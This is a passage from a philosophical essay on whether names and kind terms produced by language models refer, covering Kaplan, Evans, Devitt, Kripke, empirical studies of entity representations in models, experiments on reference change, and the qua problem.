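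Kaplan's answer for people relies on repetition. He imagines reading names aloud to someone who must count to five after each one and then say it back. If the subject sincerely tries, he has said the name he heard, however badly he pronounces it. A subject who ignores the names and recites his own list has not repeated anything, even if the sounds happen to match. Kaplan concludes that the link between hearing a word and saying it again is "a matter of intention".

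Kaplan also describes what happens in the speaker's head as a kind of storage. His mother had a doctor called Shapiro who referred her to a specialist, also called Shapiro. She told her son how grateful she was to Dr Shapiro for sending her to Dr Shapiro, and didn't notice that the two names sounded the same. She had stored them separately and drew on one or the other each time she spoke. When a speaker has instead stored two people's names as one, Kaplan calls it a "short circuit". He is inclined to think that nothing is being said when such a speaker utters the name, because the question of which name it is has no answer. He allows that one might still be able to tell whom the speaker is referring to.

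Mandelkern and Linzen use "word" for a concrete string of symbols, which may or may not mean anything. They avoid Kaplan's notion of a word, on which intentions help to determine which word something is, because saying that a model produced the word "Peano" would then assume that the model has intentions. Their definition is fair to both sides of the debate, but it doesn't settle which causal chain a use of "Tom Jones" belongs to, since the singer and the lyricist share that string.

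An intermediate position would keep Kaplan's histories and storage but drop the intention, so that a system uses the singer's name when it draws on something it acquired from uses of that name. Stone and Stojnić's account of how a speaker selects a word is close to this. The position requires the model to store the two names separately in some sense, since otherwise every "Tom Jones" it writes is a short circuit.

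### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that speakers' intentions are necessary to determine what words mean on particular occasions. Since they think language models cannot have intentions of the right kind, they conclude that the models' outputs have no meaning at all.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else present can see that it is sports equipment, and they naturally take her to be saying that it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention outweighed everything in the situation that favoured the other reading.

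The same point applies to more than words with two dictionary entries. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the second sentence is most naturally about Maya, but it can easily be about Sita once we learn that Sita can see far only with her red glasses on. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true when the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age and false when she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention even settles which English she is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. They add that she cannot intend just anything, since among Canadians in Toronto she has no reason to expect anyone to think of the car.

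They then extend the argument to all words. Any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so even a word with a single dictionary entry needs a speaker whose intentions connect it to one set of conventions. These intentions can be implicit, and children have them. Koch required something similar of speakers in his reply to Green.

The generalization is weaker than the examples. Although "bat" means Tuesday in some possible languages, nobody who contributed to the training text was speaking one of them. On a causal-historical theory, only actual histories of use are candidates for fixing what a word refers to, and "Peano" has in practice only one. "Bat", "boot" and "Tom Jones" each have several, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have found that the appeal to history leaves out what selects among them. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, replies to sceptics that words can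 also get their meaning from the language in use, whatever the user believes or intends, and that a model's words get all their meaning this way. That may be right about "gold", but "bat" has two meanings in English, and something still has to select one.

This is also how Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer externalists. They accept that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but they deny that a general intention to speak as one's community does would be enough, because the community uses "bat" in both ways. They make a related objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's proposal that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model has just one vector for the name. Either no Muhammad is the main source, or a famous boxer is, in which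 case the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

The credit score is a poor example for their purpose because the customer's name would reach the system from his own file, as in Wheeler's example of the two Samuels. A defender of the chain-of-communication view can say that the name continues the chain running through the file, no matter whom the name mostly refers to in the training text. The objection is stronger when the model produces the name "Muhammad" unprompted.

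### Why the outputs would still be useful

If chatbot output were meaningless, we would need to explain why it is useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an *ersatz meaning*, which is the meaning the words would have if a competent speaker had produced them. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In their view, nothing makes this "bat" stand for the animal. But the reader assumes that the answer is relevant, which it would be only if "bat" meant the animal, so she pretends, perhaps without noticing, that it does, and may learn something true.

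This explains how a reader interprets an ambiguous word. In the question about mammals, the surrounding text leaves her only one plausible reading. The disagreement is over whether that text only helps her work out what the word refers to or determines what it refers to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves recognise cases in which a word gets its meaning from somebody other than the person or machine producing it. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat, has no idea which kind the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her "bat" means whatever the speaker's did. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson meant, because the copier preserves her text. They also set aside cases in which a model's "tall" is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. So a word can sometimes have a meaning even if its producer lacks the relevant intention, provided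 the process preserves one earlier use and its meaning. They doubt that a model can do this for ambiguous words, because it encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Researchers have tested a very similar claim about what happens inside models.

### How models separate the bearers of a name

A reviewer of Mandelkern and Linzen's paper suggested the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", in which "kiwi" could be the fruit or the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that one can tell which it is without consulting anybody's intentions. The neighbouring sentences usually settle the question, and anyone who can see the model's probabilities can also check whether the names of other birds have become more likely continuations. The model's internal vectors for the two senses may also differ. They cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early Google model, in which Andy Coenen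 and colleagues found that the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. BERT was built to fill gaps in existing sentences, so this evidence is more about how a model represents a word it is given than about how it produces one.

Later work has turned to names. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, studied five text-generating models, all small or old by present standards: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They used about 160,000 English sentences in which each name already had a label that identified its bearer. They measured how ambiguous a name was by its entropy,

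H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the name's uses that refer to bearer i. A name with one bearer scores 0, and the score for a given number of bearers is highest when the uses split evenly among them. They tested only names that scored above 0.

For each use, they took the model's vector at the last token of the name. These models process text from left to right, so the researchers gave them each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, when the model had already processed the words that follow the name. They compressed the vectors to 20 dimensions and measured how well the uses for each bearer clustered together. A perfect score of 1 would mean that all of a bearer's vectors formed one cluster with no other bearer's vectors in it.

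The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names, well above the scores of word vectors that ignore context. The smaller Llama 2 scored 0.38 at the start of the network and 0.87 by the eighth layer. Sakata and colleagues show that its vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at the start and clearly separate by the eighth layer. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about the vector that a model first looks up for a token, but a few layers later the two Georgias no longer share one vector.

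The model might not use the clusters that researchers can see. This worry is greater because the compression method that Sakata and colleagues used looks for the directions that best separate the labelled bearers. They therefore ran an intervention on the larger Llama 2. They asked it whether X refers to A or B, such as San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the internal vector at X with one from a sentence about one of the two. With vectors from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. The vector therefore affects the model's answer, though far from reliably. Cleaner separation correlated only weakly with better answers (about 0.18). San Diego and San Francisco have different names, so success with such a pair does not show that the model can tell apart two bearers of the same name.

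Two more recent studies add a little. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), a paper on "entity cells", looks for single neurons that correspond to particular people. It lists separate neurons for "Muhammad" and "Muhammad Ali" but marks neither as trustworthy, so it does little to answer the example of the boxer. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) is more directly about how models write names. It reports that a model can produce a name of several tokens from its internal representation of the thing named, but that name would be "Tom Jones" for both the singer and the lyricist.

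Together, the results make it unlikely that models are short-circuited in every case. They show much better separation when a model reads a name in an informative sentence than anyone has yet shown when a model writes a name.

### Fixing the reference or helping a reader guess

Mandelkern and Linzen say that the sense of a word can often be "inferred" from the model's vector. A reader who infers the sense this way is using the vector as evidence, and good evidence need not determine what the sense is. Spots help a doctor to recognise measles without making the illness measles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept every number in Sakata and colleagues' paper and still say that researchers have found a better way of assigning ersatz meanings.

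To fix the reference, the internal state should do what separate storage did for Kaplan's mother. It should come from earlier uses of one man's name, and it should help cause both the present use and what the model writes next. A state that meets both conditions links this "Tom Jones" to one chain whether or not anybody looks inside the model. Surrounding text alone does not meet them, because a system in a different state could have produced the same sentences. Sita's case suggests that the surrounding text and the internal state can indicate different referents, and that for people the internal state then fixes the reference.

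Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention in a similar way. On their account, Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and she means the animal because her concept of the animal led her to speak. They would deny that a model's state is a concept of the singer, since nothing in training shows the network that its numbers stand for people. To support a similar point, they imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean something very different. A model trained on those sentences would plausibly end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours. This is true, but it should not persuade an externalist, since Putnam's Oscar and his duplicate are also the same inside and still refer to different things.

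Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT uses detailed descriptions to distinguish the bearers of a shared name, so a descriptivist like Searle would be more or less right about it. He relies partly on ChatGPT's own explanation that it weighs how famous each Tom Jones is against clues in the question and the conversation. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence. If Wheeler is right, though, choosing a causal chain by context would bring back the descriptivism that Kripke rejected.

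Context helps a model select a name, but the name's history determines its bearer, who need not fit the description in the context. Training matches a name to how people have used it, and people can be wrong. Suppose most writers credit the singer with a song that the lyricist wrote. A prompt that mentions the song will then push a model towards the singer's name, because those writers used that name. A descriptivist would have to say that the name refers to the lyricist, who fits the description. People use context in much the same way when they work out from a conversation which Tom Jones their friends mean.

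### One sentence about Tom Jones

A user asks a chatbot for one sentence about Tom Jones for a display on show business in the 1960s. The chatbot writes, "Tom Jones first won a large audience in the 1960s." One Tom Jones wrote the lyrics for *The Fantasticks*, which opened in New York in 1960, and another is the singer who had his first big hit, "It's Not Unusual", in 1965. The request and the answer fit both men equally well, so the text alone doesn't settle which one the name refers to.

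The chatbot's internal state might determine whom the sentence is about. Suppose that in 99 of 100 trials the chatbot would have gone on to write about Las Vegas and hit records, because of a state it acquired from texts about the singer. That would be good reason to say the sentence is about the singer, even if the user meant the lyricist. A person who misunderstood the request in the same way would also have said something about the singer.

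Suppose the state is evenly balanced, so that the chatbot would have continued with the singer half the time and the lyricist the other half. If the user meant the lyricist, the name can still get its reference from the user, because the chatbot took it from the user's message and passed it back, much as Sita passed on a "bat" she could not interpret. Koch allows for this kind of borrowing within a conversation, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remark about piggy-backing suggests they might too.

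The difficult case is when the state is balanced and the user had nobody in mind, perhaps because she typed the request to see what would happen. The name then has no definite bearer, and Kaplan's verdict on the short circuit seems correct. One could still call the sentence true, since it is true of both men, but it isn't about either one in particular.

Letting the chatbot continue would not change this. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the next sentence might begin with "His songs for the stage" or "His concerts in Las Vegas", and the name would have a clear bearer from then on. A person's next sentence can reveal whom she already had in mind. But the chatbot's random choice would come after the first "Tom Jones", so it would be odd if that choice settled what the name had referred to.

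People are rarely in this position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that if Sita couldn't tell which kind of bat was in the window, it would be strange for her to say flatly that a bat was stuck there. She would say that she couldn't make out what it was. A chatbot may ask which Tom Jones the user means, but it can also write the sentence without selecting either man's name.

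## Names that change their bearer

With "Tom Jones", the problem was choosing among several chains of uses. But a name's bearer can also change along a single chain, even when every speaker tries to keep it the same. Gareth Evans described such a case in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), and it became the best-known objection to Kripke's account. Evans and Michael Devitt replaced that account with causal theories in which a name's bearer depends partly on what speakers believe or think. If one of these theories is right, a machine without beliefs or thoughts may have more trouble referring than Kripke's account suggests.

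### How an island came to be called Madagascar

Evans took his case from Isaac Taylor's *Names and Their History* (1898). Taylor wrote that Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and so transferred a corrupt form of the name of part of the African mainland to Madagascar. Burgess traces the more complicated full history in *Madagascar revisited* (2014) and suggests that the decisive shift came in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth. In *The Vagaries of Reference* (2022), Michaelson uses a simplified version of the history that raises the same problem.

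In this version, people before Polo use "Madagascar" only for part of the mainland. Polo hears the name from sailors and intends to use it for whatever they do, as Kripke requires. He comes to believe the place is an island, and his *Travels* spreads that belief. Mapmakers draw a large island off East Africa and label it "Madagascar". Around 1500, winds blow the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course, and he finds an island roughly where his map shows one. Michaelson supposes that Dias and his crew immediately call it Madagascar.

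"Madagascar" now refers to the island. But a chain of speakers, all of whom meant to preserve the name's reference, leads back to people who gave the name to part of the mainland. If the baptism and the chain determine reference, anyone who says that lemurs live in Madagascar is saying something false about that part of the mainland. Evans also imagined someone accidentally switching two babies, Jack and John. Their families keep using the names as before, and in time each name refers to the other boy.

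Kripke acknowledged the problem in *Naming and Necessity* and suggested that a present intention to refer to a particular thing can override the original intention to preserve a name's reference. He admitted that reference change "requires more apparatus" than he had developed, and left the matter for later work. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* he added that speaker's reference can become semantic reference if it turns into a habit in a community. Dias's crew meant the island when they said "Madagascar", and once enough people did the same, the word came to stand for the island.

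A model without intentions could not override anything in this way. This limitation does not affect its use of "Madagascar", because people completed the change centuries before anyone wrote the model's training text, and the model only has to continue the established usage. The limitation would matter if a name were changing its bearer partly through what models write.

Michaelson defends the chain by allowing for accidental baptisms. He says Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first instance of scat, but only because other musicians later took up the style. Similarly, Dias's first use of "Madagascar" for the island counts as a baptism, not just a mistake, because people went on using the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions around the island. Michaelson calls this view *futurism*. It explains how a name's reference can change without anyone intending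 it, but it also means that what a word refers to today can depend on what people do with it later, which he concedes many will find hard to accept. In *Reference-Shifting on a Causal-Historical Account*, Wulfemeyer (2017) likewise grants that Kripke's version of the theory cannot handle these cases, and offers a revised one.

### Evans's dominant source and Devitt's groundings

Evans thought that the causal relation that matters is between a thing's "states and doings" and the information speakers associate with a name, and that Kripke had looked for it in the wrong place. In his view, a name refers to the dominant causal source of that information. What people now believe about Madagascar, such as that it has lemurs and lies in the Indian Ocean, comes mostly from the island, so they refer to the island when they use the name.

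Unlike descriptivists, who look for the person the information fits, Evans looks for the person it came from, even if it is false of that person. Suppose a journalist watches an actor leave a clinic and writes a series of false stories about his illness. Even if the stories happen to fit another actor perfectly, they are still about the one she saw.

People often have information from more than one source under a single name, so Evans needs an account of which source is dominant. He said that dominance depends on more than the amount of information. Information spread over a person's whole life might outweigh a mass of detail about one part of it, and people's reasons for being interested in that person could also count. Koch and Wiegmann (2022) point out in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* that these remarks fall well short of a worked-out theory.

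In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans described how a name changes its bearer in three phases after one person takes another's place unnoticed. At first the name still refers to the original bearer. Then, as information about the newcomer spreads and mixes with what people remember of the original, the name no longer refers to either. It becomes the newcomer's name only if the information from the original disappears. Evans thought communities would seldom reach this last phase completely, since traces of the original tend to survive for a long time.

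Devitt's theory, from his book *Designation* (1981), stays closer to Kripke's. He holds that a baptism is only the first of many occasions on which people attach a name to its bearer. He calls these occasions *groundings*. When a neighbour sees a child and greets her by name, he grounds the name in her again. A name's reference is normally stable because most of its groundings are in the same person, but a pattern of groundings in something else can eventually change the reference.

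Suppose Dias cries, "Look men, we have found Madagascar!" On Devitt's theory, as Michaelson explains it, two thoughts prompt this exclamation. One involves the name he has inherited, which still refers to the mainland, and the other involves the island he can see. Dias confuses the two. His exclamation alone does not change what the name refers to, but it contributes to a change. If enough speakers use the name because of thoughts about the island, it comes to refer to the island.

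Michaelson objects that Devitt and Evans both need a complicated voting scheme to settle how much an old grounding counts relative to a recent one, just as Searle's cluster theory needed a way to weigh descriptions. He also dislikes the implication that Dias's crew could have lived on the island for months while their word "Madagascar" still referred to the mainland. The first complaint does not seem very damaging, because reference change is often gradual and a theory that gave an exact date for it would be suspect. Michaelson himself leaves open when the old practice of using "Madagascar" for the mainland ended.

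### What people say about water and salt

Koch and Wiegmann tested whether ordinary speakers accept this kind of change. Each of their two online experiments used answers from 200 native English speakers. Participants first had to learn the difference between whether a statement is true and whether the speaker has good reason to believe it. In one exercise, a shopper tells a friend that the tomatoes are on sale, not knowing that the sale has just ended. About three-quarters of participants passed this stage.

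The first experiment used a version of Putnam's Twin Earth, where XYZ takes the place of water. A group from Earth arrives there in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says it contains water. Participants judged whether her statement was true. Half of the participants then read that the group settled there, drank and bathed in the liquid, and called it "water" for forty years. The other half read that the group slept for forty years. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement at the same pond. The second experiment had the same structure but concerned salt and a white crystal found in a cave.

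| Story | True on arrival | True after 40 years | First false, then true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, group asleep | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Water, group using the word daily | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| Salt, group asleep | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| Salt, group using the word daily | 19% | 53% | 47% |

Nobody in the stories meant to change what the words referred to, so a strict version of Kripke's account predicts no change. Many participants nevertheless thought that everyday use had changed the reference, while hardly any thought that the passage of time alone had. But in both experiments, most participants did not report a change. Koch and Wiegmann reply that Evans would not expect a quick or complete change, because the settlers still remember water and salt on Earth.

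They therefore ran a follow-up with the salt story. This time 45% reported a change after forty years. They asked the participants who had reported no change whether the statement would always be false or would become true if people went on living there for much longer, and 28% said it would become true. Koch and Wiegmann count 61% of the answers in favour of a view like Evans's or Devitt's and 39% in favour of Kripke's. They describe this majority as narrow and not decisive.

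The experiments concern words for kinds, and people may judge the names of individuals differently. The experiments also do not rule out Kripke's suggestion about overriding intentions, since Mary presumably intends to refer to the liquid in front of her. They do count against the simple view that a baptism and a chain of well-meaning speakers always preserve reference. Arguments for machine reference usually start from that view, so we should ask whether those arguments would still work if Evans or Devitt were right.

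### Information without a mind

Evans understood information as a set of beliefs and similar mental states, and Devitt's groundings work through a speaker's thoughts. Koch concedes that if both theories require such states, then names produced by a model without a mind do not refer according to either theory.

He borrows a solution from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), which proposes a method called *anthropocentric abstraction*. Philosophers developed their theories of reference by studying people, so the theories may include features that belong only to human communication. The method removes those features from an existing externalist theory, leaving a more general pattern that other systems could also fit. Similarly, someone who had only seen pendulum clocks might define a clock by its pendulum, and would have to drop that part of the definition to count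 a quartz watch as a clock.

The method does not determine which features are safe to remove. A sceptic can answer that belief is essential to reference, as keeping time is to a clock, rather than a replaceable part like the pendulum. Applying the method to Evans means asking what information does in his theory. It connects a speaker with a source in the world and guides what she goes on to say with the name. Whatever does both in a machine is a candidate for replacing information.

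Koch points out that a person's memory, a notebook and a computer can all hold the information that Barack Obama is a former US president, though each stores it differently. He suggests that in a model, the information linked with a name is roughly data about which words tend to occur around it. He then proposes that a name the model uses refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers of its training text associated with that name. The same kind of data could replace the thoughts in Devitt's theory.

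Data of this sort is probably not information in Evans's sense. The sentence in the notebook is about Obama and could be false. The word "Peano" often occurs near "axioms", but this is a fact about the word, and it would still be true if Peano had never worked on axioms. Such data cannot misinform anyone about Peano, whereas Evans's theory depends on the possibility of misinformation. Word counts are also a poor measure of dominance. If a thousand websites copy one sentence about Peano, the counts change a lot, but a person who reads all thousand copies learns only one thing about him.

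A trained model's ability to use a name is a better candidate. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, considers the objection that a model stores only probabilities of words. He argues that those probabilities can depend on what words mean, because a model can pick up features of language that nobody marked in its training text. Suppose a model consistently names Turin when users ask, in many different wordings, where Peano taught. It has a stable state that came from what people wrote about him and guides its answers. If the state had led it to name Bologna instead, people would say it had the wrong information about Peano.

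Evans identifies the source of information by tracing its causes, which can be done without first interpreting the model's words, so this argument need not assume that the model's "Peano" already refers to Peano. The people who wrote about Peano learned where he taught from records and colleagues, and that information ultimately came from his career. Once we have traced it back to him, we can say that "Bologna" would be misinformation about him. Evans's theory can therefore do without human beliefs if the state behind the model's answers, rather than a table of word counts, takes their place.

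Koch's formula hardly needs the replacement. It concerns the source of the writers' beliefs rather than of the model's stored information, and he says that this pushes the question back to human language. That makes it easy to show that the model's names refer, because nobody doubts that the writers had beliefs. But it also brings the theory back towards Kripke's, since the model's names inherit whatever reference the writers' names had.

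### Producers and consumers

In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans moved from each speaker's information to the practice of a whole community. He divided the people who use a name into *producers* and *consumers*. Producers deal directly with the name's bearer, and can recognise her and add new information about her to what the community already has. Consumers have only the information in circulation. Everybody alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Consumers could not use a name if there had never been producers, but they still use it in the full sense.

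Grindrod argues that a language model can be a consumer of a name. In training it has learned the information that people associate with the name, and it can use that information flexibly, rephrasing or expanding its answers when a user asks. It cannot be a producer, because it has no dealings with the name's bearer. On this view, models use names meaningfully but depend on people to keep those names connected to the world, a result Grindrod likes because it gives the sceptics part of what they want.

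Part of his evidence comes from a task called named entity recognition, in which a system labels the names in a text by type. Given a sentence about Barbara, who came to the UK to work in the NHS, it should label "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a location and "NHS" as an organisation. Two studies from 2022 found that early models such as BERT and GPT-2 could do this fairly well without special training. This is weak support, because a system can tell that "Barbara" is a person's name without having any information about her. The detailed answers that chatbots give about well-known people are much better evidence that these systems have the information a consumer needs.

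But having the information may not be enough, because Evans also required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod sets this condition aside. He thinks Evans included it mainly to settle which practice a speaker is joining when several people share a name, and that this might instead be settled by how the conversation continues, as in Michaelson's futurism. The example of the two Tom Joneses counts against relying on a chatbot's later words in this way, but the problem doesn't arise for a name with only one bearer.

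A model trained only on text is a consumer of every name it uses, whereas a human consumer of "Aristotle" is a producer of her friends' names. Grindrod accepts this difference but does not think it prevents reference. A robot that recognised its owner and told others what she was doing might qualify as a producer of her name.

Grindrod reaches the same conclusion through Ruth Millikan's theory of proper function. On her view, people go on using a word because it has served both speakers and hearers, and a particular use is meaningful if this history helps to explain why it occurred. No such history helps to explain the ants' trail. Grindrod argues that it does help to explain a model's output, since training makes the model sensitive to the conditions in which people have used the word. He grants that, unlike in people, the explanation involves a massive analysis of past usage.

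### One name in a thousand sentences

The following example shows how far these theories can disagree about a model's words. The names, events and figures in it are invented.

A ship's surgeon called Aldous Merrick dies in obscurity. Years later, a publisher finds a bundle of letters by another man, John Pask, and mistakenly prints them under Merrick's name. Readers believe the surgeon wrote them, and biographers use them to write his life. A language model's training text contains 1,000 sentences with the name "Aldous Merrick". Fifty derive from Merrick, through crew lists and family papers, and the other 950 from Pask, through the letters. The model writes, "Aldous Merrick crossed the Andes in 1851." Pask made that crossing, and Merrick never left the coast.

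On Kripke's account, if training can pass on reference at all, the sentence is about Merrick and is false. The name goes back to the surgeon's baptism, and every writer meant to follow earlier usage. It makes no difference that 95% of the sentences derive from somebody else. Kripke's suggestion about overriding intentions does not clearly change this, because the biographers intended to write about the surgeon and believed he had written the letters.

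On Evans's 1973 theory, the sentence is probably about Pask and is true, since most of what the writers believed about "Merrick" came from Pask's life. But counting sentences is not enough to identify the dominant source. If the 950 sentences all describe one expedition, while the other 50 cover Merrick's birth, family, career and death, Merrick could still be the dominant source. If 900 of the 950 are copies of a single sentence, the case for Pask is weaker still.

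Evans's later theory favours Merrick as the bearer of the name. The people who knew the surgeon and called him "Merrick" were the producers of the name, and nobody who knew Pask ever called him that. The biographers are consumers who have added Pask's adventures to the information about Merrick. Grindrod allows that consumers with enough influence might change a practice, so a long and successful tradition of such biographies could make the case less clear.

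In Devitt's theory, what a name refers to depends on the number of groundings, not the number of sentences that use the name. People grounded the name in Merrick whenever they used it in his presence, and nobody grounded it in Pask by meeting him. So the name refers to Merrick, unless reading a man's letters is close enough to dealing with him to count as a grounding.

Suppose instead that a nurse accidentally switched two babies shortly after Merrick's baptism. The other boy grew up as Aldous Merrick and became an explorer. Fifty of the sentences derive from the baptised baby, through the parish register and a letter about his birth, and 950 derive from the explorer. The numbers are the same as before, but here people spent decades talking to the explorer and calling him "Merrick".

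| Theory | Publisher's mistake | Switched babies |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke, baptism and chain only | Merrick, the surgeon | The baptised baby |
| Kripke, with overriding intentions | Probably the surgeon | The explorer |
| Evans, dominant source | Probably Pask | The explorer |
| Evans, producers and consumers | The surgeon | The explorer |
| Devitt, groundings | Probably the surgeon | The explorer |

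In the second case, the most natural answer by far is that the name refers to the explorer, and only the strict version of Kripke's account implies otherwise. In the first case, most people would probably say that Merrick did not write the letters or cross the Andes, which counts against the dominant-source theory. Devitt's theory and Evans's later theory give the natural answer in both cases. On either theory, the model's "Merrick" refers to the man whose acquaintances used the name for him, no matter how many sentences in the training text derive from someone else.

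Skewed training text can also make a name refer to one person when a model uses it and another when everyone else does. Suppose most English writers know Merrick from the family papers, and Pask's letters are rare but happen to dominate one model's training text. On Koch's adaptation of Evans, that model's "Merrick" could refer to Pask, while the name in an ordinary encyclopedia refers to the surgeon. Koch guards against this by requiring "sufficiently large and qualified data sets". That requirement is easy to meet for Peano, about whom many people have written independently, but a model may learn a minor figure's name from only a handful of documents that all repeat one mistake.

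## Natural kind terms

Names are only a small part of what a chatbot writes. If training passed on the reference of names but not of other words, then in a chatbot's sentence "Peano drank water", "Peano" could refer to Peano while "water" referred to nothing.

Koch thinks kind terms need no separate argument. Baptising gold from a sample, as Kripke imagined, takes a more complicated intention than naming a baby, because the word has to cover everything of the same kind as the sample, including things nobody has seen. But language models rarely introduce words. They take over existing ones, and people pass on kind terms in much the same way as names. So if training passes on the reference of "Peano", it should also pass on the reference of "water", "tiger" and "elm".

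Some of Koch's other examples fit Kripke's account of baptism less well. Nobody could point to a sample of electrons, and jade, which Koch lists among the chemical kinds, is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. This does little to weaken Koch's argument, because if training passes on a word's reference, it shouldn't matter how the word first got it.

### Words that start from examples

Koch extends the argument beyond natural kinds by drawing on Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger. Nimtz calls a word a *paradigm term* if it applies to things because of how they relate to actual examples. Something counts as water, for instance, if it is the same liquid as a certain sample, given what that sample is actually like. Haslanger holds a similar view about *objective types*, groupings whose members have something in common whether or not anyone can say what it is. She argues that people can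 attach a word to such a type by pointing to examples, and that objective types exist in the social world as well as in the natural world. Koch concludes that a chatbot's "money", "woman" and "point guard" (a position in basketball) can refer too.

The extension also helps with Häggqvist and Wikforss's complaint that externalism about kind terms depends on each kind having a microscopic essence, an idea that many philosophers of science reject. In *Natural Kind Terms Again*, Raatikainen thinks the theory is in less trouble than they suggest. Koch doesn't have to take a side in this dispute, because Nimtz's account only requires the similarities between the examples to be fairly objective.

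But the less a word is like a chemical term, the harder it is to say which similarity among its examples matters. The coins in someone's hand are all money, but they are also all metal, round and British. Someone who holds them out to teach a child the word "money" is also holding out examples of metal.

### The qua problem

The same difficulty arises for natural kinds. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny consider a person who introduces a word by applying it to an echidna, a spiny egg-laying animal from Australia and New Guinea. The word is meant for everything with the same underlying nature as the sample. But the animal is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so Devitt and Sterelny ask what makes it true that the speaker named it as an echidna and not as a mammal. This is the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory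 of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, points out that a version of it arises for names. For most of history people could see only one side of the Moon, yet they named the whole Moon.

Devitt and Sterelny answer that the namer must have both causal contact with the sample and a description in mind, perhaps unconsciously, such as "this species of animal". Philosophers call this a *hybrid* theory because it combines causes with descriptions.

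The hybrid theory revives some of the problems with descriptivism. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we should say that cats are not animals after all. On the hybrid theory, if the people who introduced "cat" had a species of animal in mind, we should instead say that their word named nothing and there are no cats. Reinikainen adds that the description's own reference needs explaining. If naming cats requires a prior grasp of "animal", we still have to explain how people came to refer to animals, and children usually learn "dog" before "animal".

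Other philosophers have looked for an answer that uses causes alone. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, examines a proposal by Max Deutsch, who compares naming to pouring hot acid into a glass beaker. If the beaker breaks, it does so because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic. Similarly, Deutsch says, a man calls the creature in front of him an "elephant" because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic replies that the thickness of the glass also helped to cause the breakage. Since an event can have many causes, causes alone may not determine the one kind that a kind term needs to pick out.

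Reinikainen singles out one kind causally, by looking for the property that explains most of the features the namer noticed. Water's molecular structure explains its boiling point, its freezing point and why it dissolves so many things. Being a cat explains the whiskers, the hunting and the cuteness, whereas being a mammal explains much less. Reinikainen restricts the proposal to kinds that people can observe, and he admits that it doesn't show why a namer names the whole cat rather than a brief stage in its life. The proposal also depends on what the namer noticed, so it may still require minds.

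Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, says the qua problem suggests that the causal theory ultimately relies on "unexplained intentionality". That is, the namer's thought must be about one kind before the word can be. If so, whoever introduced the word "echidna" must have had a mind. It doesn't follow that everyone who uses the word later must have the same thought.

### Water and oxygen

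Ostertag uses a puzzle of this type against Mandelkern and Linzen, separately from his objection that they leave out intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen say that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth because of the liquid in each word's history. Ostertag argues that this history cannot give the word its reference.

Ostertag begins with a theory of explanation. According to *contrastivists*, to ask why something is so is to ask why it is so rather than otherwise. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. Ostertag's example is paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. Suppose John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan don't. If his friends never had syphilis, "He had untreated syphilis" explains the difference, even though only about one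 in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis.

Mandelkern and Linzen's answer passes this test when the alternative is XYZ. People on Earth developed their use of "water" around H₂O, and XYZ played no part in it. But Ostertag asks why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains an oxygen atom, so whenever people dealt with water they also dealt with oxygen. The history of the word includes both, so it cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

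He tries several ways of making the history more specific.

| What might favour H₂O over oxygen | Ostertag's objection |
|---|---|
| The use of "water" traces back to H₂O, perhaps to a baptism | It traces back to oxygen too |
| Ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" around H₂O | Oxygen is present on all the same occasions |
| Chemists use "water" only around pure samples of H₂O | Chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water |
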